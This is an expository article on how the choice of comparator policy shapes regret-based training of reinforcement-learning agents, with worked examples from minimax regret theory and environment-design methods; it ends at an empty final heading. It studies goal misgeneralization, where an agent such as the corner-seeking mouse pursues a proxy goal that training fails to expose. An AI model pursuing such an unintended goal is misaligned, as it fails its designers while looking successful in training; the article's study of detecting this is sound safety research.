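# Choosing the reference policy when regret is used to train safe agents

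## Regret and the policy it is measured against

Regret is the return that another policy, called the comparator or reference policy, would have earned, minus the return the agent earned. Statisticians began using the idea around 1950 to make choices under uncertainty. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, now use it both to grade agents and to train them. Part of the interest comes from AI safety. An agent can do well throughout training while pursuing something its designers never intended, and searching for high-regret situations during training might expose this before anyone deploys the agent. The choice of reference policy matters because the same behaviour can have high regret against one policy and no regret against another.

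### Policies, levels and returns

A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent can be in. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards over time. Most work discounts later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a piece of cheese is worth 1, reaching it at step 5 yields 0.59 and reaching it at step 20 yields 0.12, so delay lowers the return. The return usually also depends on chance, so the quantity that matters is the expected return, written V.

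The cheese comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, whose running example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The walls and the position of the cheese vary from maze to maze. Fix all such details and the result is a level, one fully specified version of the environment. The regret of a policy in a level is then

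G(policy, level) = V(comparator, level) − V(policy, level).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure regret against the best possible policy for each level, so regret is never negative. If regret is measured against a weaker policy, it can be negative, which means the agent did better than that policy.

In most of the mouse's training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns as much as one that has learned to go to the cheese, so its regret is zero. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal. If the cheese is instead somewhere else, five steps from the mouse, the best policy earns 0.59 and the corner-seeking mouse earns nothing, so its regret is 0.59. A level where pursuing the proxy goal reduces return under the true goal is called a distinguishing level. If such levels are rare in training, the mouse can keep both its wrong goal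 and its maze-running skills in deployment, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

### A constant inside every level

Within any one level, the policy with the highest return has the lowest regret, whichever comparator is used. Regret is the comparator's return minus the agent's, and the agent can't affect the comparator's return if the comparator starts the level afresh. (It may be able to if the comparator takes over partway through, in a situation the agent has created.) If the comparator earns 10, a policy that earns 9 has regret 1 and a policy that earns 6 has regret 4. If the comparator earns 5, the regrets are −4 and −1, so the difference between the two policies is still 3.

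If levels appear in fixed proportions, an agent's average regret is the comparator's average return minus the agent's own. The comparator's average return doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising average return.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, already use this algebra. They run the policy, record the return that followed each action, and adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, derives the standard refinement, which is to subtract from the return, before computing the update, a "baseline" that depends on the state but not on the action. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 however the parameters change, so the gradient of that sum is zero and the baseline does not change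 the expected update.

Suppose an agent picks between two actions with equal probability, and they return 10 and 8. Each sampled update is the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. In units of the gradient of the better action's probability, the update is +20 when the agent takes the better action and −16 when it takes the other. The average is +2, but individual updates push the policy in opposite directions. Subtracting a baseline of 9 from each return makes both updates exactly +2, which removes the noise without changing the average.

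A baseline in this sense helps an agent learn faster what it would have learned anyway, but a comparator has to change what the agent learns if it is to improve safety. (The term "baseline policy" can also mean an existing policy that serves as the comparator.) A constant within each level can't change how policies rank on that level or under a fixed average over levels, so the comparator has to affect learning in some other way.

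### Two policies, two levels

The reference policy can affect which policy the designer chooses as soon as the designer does something other than average over levels. Suppose an agent will face either an easy level or a hard one and can't tell which. It must commit to policy A, which returns 9 in the easy level and 2 in the hard one, or to policy B, which returns 6 and 3. The designer doesn't know how often each level will come up and wants to protect against the worst case. Regret could be measured against an oracle, which acts optimally in each level and returns 10 and 3, or against the policy already in use, which returns 5 and 2.5.

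| Score | A, easy | A, hard | B, easy | B, hard | Worst for A | Worst for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Regret against the oracle (10 and 3) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Regret against the existing policy (5 and 2.5) | −4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Policy A returns 9 in the easy level and 2 in the hard level, while policy B returns 6 and 3. B is better under the maximin rule, which compares worst returns. Both policies have their lowest return in the hard level, so A's 3-point advantage in the easy level doesn't count. A is better when regret is measured against the oracle, which returns 10 in the easy level and 3 in the hard level. A's worst regret is then 1, while B's is 4, from the easy level. B is better again when regret is measured against the existing policy, because A falls 0.5 short of that policy in the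 hard level and B never falls short. These results still hold if the agent can randomize between A and B.

The ranking of A and B depends on how the comparator's return varies between levels, not on its overall strength. A always has less regret than B in the easy level, so A can rank below B only because of its regret in the hard level, which is the comparator's return there minus 2. B's regret in the easy level is the comparator's return there minus 6. A therefore has the lower worst-case regret exactly when the comparator earns more than 4 points more in the easy level than in the hard one. The oracle's margin is 7, so A ranks higher against it, while the existing policy's margin is 2.5, so B ranks higher. A weak comparator that earned 8 in the easy level and 1 in the hard one would also have a margin of 7, and A would again rank higher. Ranking by worst return is the special case in which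 the comparator earns the same in every level.

A designer who knew the probability of each level could choose between policies without a comparator. If the easy level comes up more than a quarter of the time, A has the higher average return, whatever the comparator. Murphy contrasts a Bayesian agent, which needs a prior over environments and maximises expected return under it, with a regret-minimising agent, which needs no prior and is measured against the best policy in hindsight. When the probabilities are missing, the comparator partly replaces them, because it determines how heavily a shortfall in one level weighs against a shortfall in another.

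Sometimes a designer wants only an assurance that the new agent is nowhere worse than the one it replaces, not a ranking. The comparator then sets a pass mark, so its overall strength matters even within a single level. B passes against the existing policy and A fails, but both would have passed if the existing policy had earned 2 in the hard level instead of 2.5. Neither passes against the oracle unless the designer tolerates some shortfall. With a tolerance of 1, A passes but B still fails.

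The comparator can also affect training through the choice of levels, and this is the route of most interest for safety. In unsupervised environment design, a process called the adversary repeatedly selects or builds levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent maximises return on those levels. Suppose the agent currently plays B. If the adversary measures regret against the oracle, the regret is 4 in the easy level and 0 in the hard one, so it selects the easy level until the agent stops wasting points there. If it measures regret against the existing policy instead, the regrets are −1 and −0.5, so it selects the hard level. Changing only the comparator therefore reverses the curriculum.

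In the mouse example, the hope is that the adversary will move the cheese. If the mouse always heads for the corner, mazes with the cheese there yield no regret and mazes with the cheese elsewhere yield high regret. An adversary that seeks regret will therefore drift towards the distinguishing levels, even if no one has specified the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under idealised conditions, including that the comparator is optimal.

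The columns of the table can be rewards instead of levels. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the environment fixed and vary the reward, because people find it hard to put exact numbers on what they want. They start from a set of rewards consistent with what a user has said so far. A policy's regret under one of these rewards is the return of the best policy for that reward minus the policy's own return, and an adversary picks the reward that makes this difference largest. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy could beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. When δ is still too large, they ask the user yes-or-no questions about particular rewards, choosing questions that seem likely to reduce it. On this reading, A and B are two plans for a user with one of two possible tastes, and the comparator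 determines how much disappointing the user under one taste counts against disappointing them under the other.

### Savage's rule

Choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest is the minimax regret rule, and it goes back to the American statistician Leonard Savage and an article called *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The article began as a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had recast statistics as a theory of action and proposed choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. As Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the episode, Savage wrote I(a, s) for the expected income from act a in state of the world s, and defined the loss as

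L(a, s) = max over a′ of I(a′, s) − I(a, s).

Under Savage's rule, a person should pick the act with the smallest maximum loss. This loss is the same as regret against an oracle, with "act" replaced by "policy", "state" by "level" and "income" by "return". Savage avoided the word "regret" because he found it "charged with emotion" and thought it likely to suggest that the person always finds out what the loss was.

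Wald's own rule used the negative of income, with no comparator. In the problems Wald thought typical, the best available income is zero in every state, so his rule and the regret rule coincide. In other problems they can differ, and Savage thought Wald's version untenable. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the revised edition of a 1954 book, argues this with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying another gives an income of −1 in units of utility. Using it gives 1 if it is sound and −10 if it isn't. Someone who guards against the lowest income would throw the ladder away, which is sensible without a test, but would also do so whatever a test showed. With a test that errs one time in twenty in either direction, trusting the result gives an average income of −1.45 if the ladder is defective. This is lower than −1, so the worst-income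 rule favours discarding the ladder untested. But trusting the test gives a regret of at most 0.45, while discarding the ladder untested gives a regret of 2 if it was sound, so the regret rule favours using the test.

Another of Savage's examples shows more directly that the subtraction removes payoffs no decision can affect. There are three coins, two of one denomination and one of another, and a person must say whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin first costs 1. The person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and collects a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. No decision affects the tax or the bonus, so neither counts toward the loss. The minimax act is to look at a coin chosen at random and guess the opposite denomination, for an expected loss of 1 plus a one-third chance of 8, or 3⅔. Under the worst-income rule, only the penny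 cases count, because the tax and bonus make them all worse than any dime case. The best act is then to guess "penny" without looking, which is wrong whenever the odd coin is a dime. A training level where the return is low whatever the agent does has the same effect on maximin return, and subtracting the comparator's return removes that effect.

Savage's comparator could choose only from the acts open to the person. In the two-level table, it takes the better of A and B in each level and earns 9 and 3, compared with the oracle's 10 and 3. Savage also let people randomise, and against this comparator, which is slightly weaker than the oracle, the best choice is to play A with probability 3/4, for a worst regret of 0.75. The list of permitted options is part of the definition, so adding an option, even one nobody should take, can change which choice is best.

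Savage himself gave a counterexample to minimax regret, an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would vanish from American cars by 1970. Losing the bet and missing a win cost the same, so the rule recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept, though anyone at the time would happily have bet against it. Savage thought the rule reasonable mainly where the guaranteed maximum loss is small compared with the losses the alternatives might bring, and by the 1972 preface he was listing minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. The ladder argument also has critics. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses Giovanni Parmigiani's 1992 claim that minimax regret has the same flaw Savage had found in Wald's rule, which is that it can recommend ignoring even extensive information.

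These are serious objections to minimax regret as a general theory of rational choice. They bite less hard on its use in training. The trouble with the car bet is that the rule gives an absurdly unlikely outcome the same standing as a likely one, and for someone worried about goal misgeneralization that is close to being the attraction, because the levels that separate the true goal from the proxy are precisely the ones that hardly ever come up. But the rule can give those levels their due only if the comparator's return in them is right, and "the best possible return" hides several decisions. Anyone who uses regret to train or judge an agent has to settle the following:

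- How does one estimate the comparator's return? The 10 and the 3 in the table came for free. In a newly generated maze nobody has them.
- What does the comparator know? The oracle may owe its 10 and 3 to seeing which level it is in, which the agent can't do.
- What may it do? If it can use options that are off limits to the agent, obeying the rules will register as regret.
- Where does one test it? It might run from the start of the level, or take over in whatever situation the agent has got itself into, and the second can hide a mistake that the agent has already made.
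- Is it an optimum or merely a policy that exists? The table gives opposite answers for the two.
- Which reward scores it? Both terms of the subtraction use the same one, and if that reward is wrong, an agent can do harm and show no regret at all.

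## What minimax regret guarantees when the comparator is perfect

Suppose the designer knows the exact best return for every level, without having to estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results for this case about agents like the mouse that runs to the corner. Training for average return can leave the wrong goal in place if the mazes that expose it are rare enough, but training for minimax regret can't, however rare those mazes are. Both proofs are short, and they show which properties of the comparator the guarantee depends on.

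### Which levels expose a proxy goal

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, since the quickest way to the corner is also the quickest way to the cheese.

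The words "at least one" have some odd consequences. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, no policy earns any proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that sits still. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing even though nothing draws the mouse away from the cheese. If walls seal off the cheese instead, all policies are equally good under the true goal, so the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. When C is above zero, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some true reward, but never more than C.

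In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### What a good average can hide

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues study all policies that score within a tolerance ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

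This policy is built level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, it loses nothing in a share 1 − α of the levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

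Let α be 0.01, ε be 0.02 and β be 0.9. Ignore discounting, and suppose the mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and reaches the cheese only when it is there, averages 0.99 in training. The best possible average is 1, so training that stops within ε of the best can produce this mouse. In deployment, the same mouse averages 0.1.

Rarity matters because a limit on average regret allows all of the error to fall in a few levels. If a policy's average regret in training is at most ε, its average regret on the distinguishing levels in training is at most ε/α. With ε at 0.02 and α at 0.1, that limit is 0.2. With α at 0.01 it is 2, which rules nothing out when returns can't exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would lower it to 0.01. At zero tolerance, if every level has some chance of appearing in training and the policy can see which level it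 is in, the policy with the best average return and the minimax regret policy are both optimal in every level, so the two objectives differ only in where they allow mistakes.

The theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy is among the acceptable ones, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Which policy training finds depends on what the agent learns most readily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects. Training had not specified which object to prefer, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an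 agent would choose more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second. So a proxy goal that is easy to notice, or that the agent learned early, is probably more dangerous than its share of the acceptable policies suggests.

### Why minimax regret closes the gap

Now an adversary chooses the levels, and we accept any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy's average return is within ε of the best achievable under any distribution over the same levels.

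The proof starts from a policy with no regret anywhere. Because the agent sees which level it is in, a single policy can copy the best policy for each level whenever it finds itself there. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and an acceptable policy has regret of at most ε in every level. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so for any deployment distribution

average regret in deployment ≤ largest regret in any level ≤ ε.

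The policy that copies the best policy for each level also has the best average return. Average regret therefore equals the shortfall from that return, which completes the proof.

The bound doesn't depend on α, β, C or the proxy goal. With the earlier numbers, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner. A tolerance of 0.02 excludes it whether such mazes make up one in a hundred training levels or one in a million. Every remaining policy earns at least 0.98 in every maze, so it averages at least 0.98 in deployment.

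The tolerance still allows some proxy-seeking behaviour. A mouse that runs to the corner on 2% of its attempts in each maze has a regret of 0.02, which is within the tolerance. With discounting, so is the regret of a mouse that always visits the corner first when the detour reduces its return by less than 0.02. The theorem limits how much return the agent loses but doesn't determine what the agent is pursuing. Whether a loss of 0.02 is small depends on what the reward measures.

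An imperfect adversary still gives a bound. If it always finds levels where the regret is within η of the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η, so with ε = 0.02 and η = 0.03 it is 0.05. But if the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, it measures zero regret for the corner-seeking mouse when the true maximum is 1, which makes η equal to 1 and the bound useless.

### The same adversary without a comparator

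The corner-seeking mouse has high regret in these mazes only because the comparator reaches the cheese. If the comparator also ran to the corner, both would get no reward, the regret would be zero, and the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cheese.

The adversary could do without a comparator by looking for levels where the agent's return is lowest. This is the maximin rule, and Savage's objection to Wald applies to it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which introduced regret-seeking adversaries of this kind, gives an extreme case in which maximin prefers a policy that earns 0 in each of two levels to one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second.

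Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how little a policy can achieve and still satisfy the maximin rule. Let m be the best possible return in the hardest level. No policy can guarantee more than m, so any policy that earns at least m in every level is a maximin policy. One such policy earns as little as it can in each level without falling below m. Suppose the hardest maze has cheese 20 steps away, worth 0.12 at a discount of 0.9 per step. In a maze with cheese 5 steps away, worth 0.59, a maximin mouse may still take 20 steps, visiting the corner first if there is time. If even one maze is unsolvable, m is zero and every policy qualifies. Filtering out the unsolvable mazes would raise m, but only to the best possible return in the hardest remaining maze.

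When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed walls at random and put the cheese in the corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 18% of mazes. When they trained with adversaries that selected levels for low return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversaries' stored levels for most training mixes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. They suspect the main cause was that the adversaries found levels, solvable or not, where the agent never came across any reward and so had nothing to learn from.

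Dennis and colleagues had found a similar result with adversaries that built mazes block by block. One adversary was trained to maximise regret, with a second trained agent standing in for the optimum, and the other to minimise return. In two difficult, unseen mazes, agents trained against the regret-maximising adversary succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for those trained against the return-minimising one. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, an adversary that could push on the joints without limit drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

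Maximin planning is usually criticised as too cautious. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) considers problems such as choosing medical treatments, where the planner has a set of candidate models and doesn't know which is right. Because a plan made for the worst model can perform poorly under most of the others, the paper minimises the largest regret instead. Its method splits regret into the amount lost at each step, which makes an exact solution practical if the uncertainties at different steps are independent. If they aren't, exact minimisation is intractable, and treating them as independent anyway gives the adversary too much power, because it can then combine the worst parts of different models.

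### When no policy is best everywhere

In supervised learning, the counterpart of an unsolvable maze is noise that no predictor can remove. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares minimising the worst loss over a set of possible test distributions with minimising the worst regret. Regret on a distribution is the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss that any available predictor achieves on it.

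Their simplest case is a coin that lands heads with some probability μ between ½ and 1. The predictor must name a single number f, and its loss is the squared difference between f and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The expected loss is

μ(1 − μ) + (f − μ)².

The first term is noise, which is the same for every f, and the second is regret. Minimising the worst loss gives f = ½, because the fair coin is the noisiest and f = ½ is the best prediction for it. But if the coin always lands heads, this prediction has a regret of ¼. Minimising the worst regret gives f = ¾, with a regret of at most 1/16, but raises the expected loss with a fair coin from ¼ to 5/16.

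Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with three predictors and two possible distributions, where subtracting the best loss arguably leads to the wrong choice. One of the losses exceeds 0.5 by an arbitrarily small amount, set here to 0.01.

| Predictor | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Regret, first | Regret, second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
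| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Y has the smallest worst regret. Its loss is 0.01 lower than Z's on the first distribution but 0.5 higher on the second, which seems a poor trade. Minimax regret selects Y because of X, although neither rule selects X itself. X is perfect on the first distribution, so Y and Z both have large regret there, and the 0.01 difference between them decides the choice. Without X, the best loss on the first distribution would be 0.5. Y's worst regret would still be 0.5, but Z's would be 0.01, so minimax regret would select Z.

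In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, one policy matches the comparator in every level at once, so regret in one level never has to be traded against regret in another. Agarwal and Zhang similarly show that if a single predictor is nearly the best for every distribution, minimising the worst regret gives nearly the best loss on each, up to sampling error. If no such predictor exists, they guarantee only that the regret on each distribution is at most about the smallest achievable worst regret, which may be large.

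### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The comparator has to be optimal in each level separately. If its return in some maze is 0.5 too low, the agent can fall 0.5 short of the optimal return there and still have zero regret, so underestimates do the most harm in distinguishing levels.

The policy also has to observe everything that distinguishes one level from another. The proof uses this assumption both to show that zero regret is achievable and to convert average regret into lost return. When the agent can't tell which level it is in, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound gets looser.

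Dennis and colleagues give a different guarantee that doesn't require the agent to see the level. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret never selects it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still cites this result, stating that an agent in equilibrium with its adversary can solve every solvable level.

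The condition on returns holds comfortably with a discount of 0.999 per step and a limit of 128 steps, because reaching the cheese then gives a return of between 0.88 and 1. With a discount of 0.9 it can fail. Suppose the mouse can't tell two mazes apart, and the best returns in them are 0.59 and 0.12. A slow plan reaches the cheese at step 20 in both mazes, while a fast plan reaches it at step 5 in the first maze and never in the second. The slow plan's largest regret is 0.47, in the first maze, and the fast plan's is 0.12, in the second. If these are the only plans, minimax regret selects the fast one, even though it fails in a solvable maze. Allowing the mouse to randomise doesn't help much, since it would still use the fast plan about four times in five.

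Both terms of the regret must use the correct reward, even in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these levels. Such errors matter more when an adversary seeks out strange levels, because training then gives heavy weight to situations the designer may never have considered.

Finally, developers must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. This assumption is reasonable when a simulator or a learned model of the world can generate a wide range of situations. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in all of them, so it counts as a perfect minimax regret policy.

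### Every mix of these levels, and no others

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of their guarantee. If a policy is within ε of the best average return under every distribution over the levels, its largest regret is within ε of the minimum. Those distributions include the ones that put all their weight on a single level, so the policy's regret can't exceed ε in any level.

A policy must therefore have near-minimax regret to be robust to every possible mix of levels, whatever objective it was trained on. But designers don't necessarily have to train with an adversary, and they may not need this much robustness. Someone who knows roughly what deployment will look like could accept a policy that fails in levels it will almost never encounter. In theory, one policy can be optimal in every level, so robustness needn't reduce performance in common levels. But a network of limited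 size may have to give up some of that performance to do well in rare levels.

The designer also decides what counts as a level. If every maze in the set contains one piece of cheese, the theorem gives no bound for a maze with two pieces, or with a trap beside the cheese. Two policies can have zero regret on every level in the set and behave completely differently outside it. Brown and Young's two-object mazes were outside their agents' training in this way. When the goals of the two training stages shared a colour or a shape, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change which objects an agent preferred.

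## How training methods estimate what the comparator would achieve

The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that the designer knows the best possible return in every level. A training program can measure the agent's return by running the agent, but it has to get the comparator's return from somewhere else. Most methods use a substitute, and the resulting error has a simple form:

estimated regret = true regret − (best possible return − substitute's return).

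If the substitute falls short of the best return by as much as the agent does, the estimate is zero. (The agent's own term can also be wrong, since some methods predict it instead of measuring it.)

In one example maze, the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and far from the top-left corner. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so the oracle earns 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The mouse has learned to run to the corner, so it earns 0 and its true regret is about 0.98. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret should pick this one repeatedly.

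### Solving the level outright

In a small maze, a shortest-path search can calculate the best return exactly. It uses the maze layout to count the d steps from the mouse to the cheese, then outputs the best return, γ^d. Subtracting the mouse's average return gives a regret of 0.98 in the test maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include an exact solver among the comparators in their experiments.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Regrets* that exact regret requires the optimal policy for every level, which is infeasible to compute in all but the simplest tasks. A solver that computes this policy may also see the whole map when the agent sees only the nearest squares, in which case the agent cannot eliminate some of the regret.

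If no solver exists for a level, one can train a fresh agent on that level alone and use its final return as the estimate. Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), a method from 2022, applies this idea to define feasibility: a level is feasible if an agent could reach a set benchmark return there with enough training. A specialist trained on one level is a good comparator for the corner-seeking mouse because it has never seen a maze with cheese in the corner, so it has no reason to go to the corner. The specialist can still fail if random wandering never reaches the cheese, because it then has no reward to learn from.

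The main drawback is the amount of training required. If each specialist needs 1,000 episodes, training one for each level in a batch of 5,000 candidates takes five million episodes before the main agent has learned anything.

### A second agent as the comparator

The 2020 method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), avoids this cost by training a single comparator for all levels. The agent that the designer wants is the protagonist, and the comparator is the antagonist. In each round the adversary builds a level, both agents play it, and the program computes

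estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the estimated regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The adversary gets no reward for mazes that neither agent can solve or that both solve equally well, so as the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes that the antagonist still solves better.

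In the test maze, the estimate is right if the antagonist takes the shortest path to the cheese. It is zero if the antagonist also runs to the corner, which may well happen because both agents learn from the same levels.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports a failure of this kind in mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal. In most random mazes, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. PAIRED's agent did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. According to the paper, an antagonist that has never needed the key also fails in these mazes, so the adversary gets no reward for building them and neither agent practises on them. In ordinary mazes, PAIRED did about as well as training on random levels. It also took about 23.5 hours per run, compared with about 7 for the replay method described next.

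### Scoring levels from the agent's own record

Prioritized level replay (PLR) uses neither an antagonist nor a trained level builder. A random generator produces levels, the agent plays each one, and the program assigns it a score meant to approximate regret. High-scoring levels go into a buffer. Much of the training replays levels from this buffer, favouring those with high scores and those the agent hasn't seen for a while. In one common version, levels are ranked by score and each is weighted by 1 divided by its rank, so the top level comes up twice as often as the second. A stricter variant, robust PLR, updates the policy only on replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring.

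ACCEL extends PLR by making small random edits, such as adding or removing a wall, to levels that have scored well. It puts the edited levels in the buffer if they also score well, so difficulty can build up over many edits. In both algorithms the adversary does little more than filter levels by score, so the choice of score determines what the agent trains on.

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the highest return the agent has ever earned in the level, R_max, as the comparator's return. For the agent's own return it uses the value function, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the return from the current state. Writing V̂(s_t) for the prediction at step t,

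MaxMC = average over t of [R_max − V̂(s_t)].

If the mouse once earned 0.95 in a maze and now expects 0.4 throughout, the score is 0.55. A variant called max-latest subtracts the agent's latest return instead of a prediction. This removes the prediction error from the agent's term but doesn't change the comparator.

Both versions can overestimate regret when returns are partly random. Suppose a level gives a return of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the agent does. The best return so far will soon be 1, while the average return will stay near 0.5. The estimated regret will therefore average about 0.5 however long the agent trains, although the true regret is zero.

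Positive value loss, or PVL, has no explicit comparator. It starts from the surprise at each step,

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t),

which is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. Adding up the surprises from step t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step, gives the advantage estimate A_t. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. Then

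PVL = average over t of max(A_t, 0).

The score is high when the agent does better than its value function predicted, so the implicit comparator is the agent itself when it exceeds that prediction. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* observes that this is an odd match for regret, because an agent would usually do worse than expected on a challenging level. PLR originally averaged the absolute value of A_t, so results worse than predicted also raised the score.

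### What the scores track

A simplified case shows how much these scores can differ from regret. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, rewards are not discounted, γλ is 1, and the value function makes the same prediction throughout an episode. If the agent succeeds with probability p in a solvable level, its true regret is 1 − p.

Suppose the value function correctly predicts the agent's probability of success, p. Every step of a successful episode then has an advantage of 1 − p. Failed episodes have a negative advantage, which PVL sets to zero, so the average PVL is p(1 − p). MaxMC gives 1 − p, the true regret, as soon as the agent has succeeded once.

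If the agent can't tell hard levels from easy ones by looking, the value function predicts the average success rate, say 0.8, in every level. PVL is then 0.2p, and MaxMC is 0.2 in every level the agent has ever solved and −0.8 in the others.

| Success rate p | True regret | PVL, correct predictions | MaxMC, correct predictions | PVL, prediction always 0.8 | MaxMC, prediction always 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
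| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With the poor value function, positive value loss (PVL) is highest on the levels the agent always solves, where regret is lowest. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) now gives the same score to a level the agent solves one time in ten as to one it has mastered.

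Rutherford and colleagues looked for such distortions in a simulated robot that steers by laser range readings and sees little of its surroundings. They took an agent trained with PLR, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over its range of success rates, and computed the scores for each. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions are the root cause, which fits the arithmetic above.

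As expected, PLR and ACCEL mostly replayed levels the agents could already solve, though both methods are meant to find levels where the agents fail. Averaged over training, the agents succeeded in about 85% of attempts at the levels in PLR's buffers and about 95% in ACCEL's.

Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring levels directly by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and call this score learnability. They reason that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The score peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Their algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, periodically runs the agent on thousands of random levels, estimates p for each, and trains on the highest-scoring ones together with some random levels. The levels it selected had an average success rate of 59%.

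To test robustness, each agent was run on 10,000 sampled solvable levels, then again on the small percentage where it did worst. Sampling For Learnability beat PLR and ACCEL on this measure in robot navigation and in mazes. In single-robot navigation, only an idealised method matched it. That method drew only on levels known to be solvable and ranked them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This score is very close to true regret, so regret seems to be a good guide when it is estimated well.

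The same 1 − p score did badly when the generator could also propose unsolvable levels, because those score highest. To exclude them, the score would need to account for whether the comparator can solve the level. Learnability excludes them without this information by giving a score of zero to every level the agent has never solved. But this also excludes the test maze, where the mouse has a success rate of zero and a regret of 0.98.

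### Newer estimators

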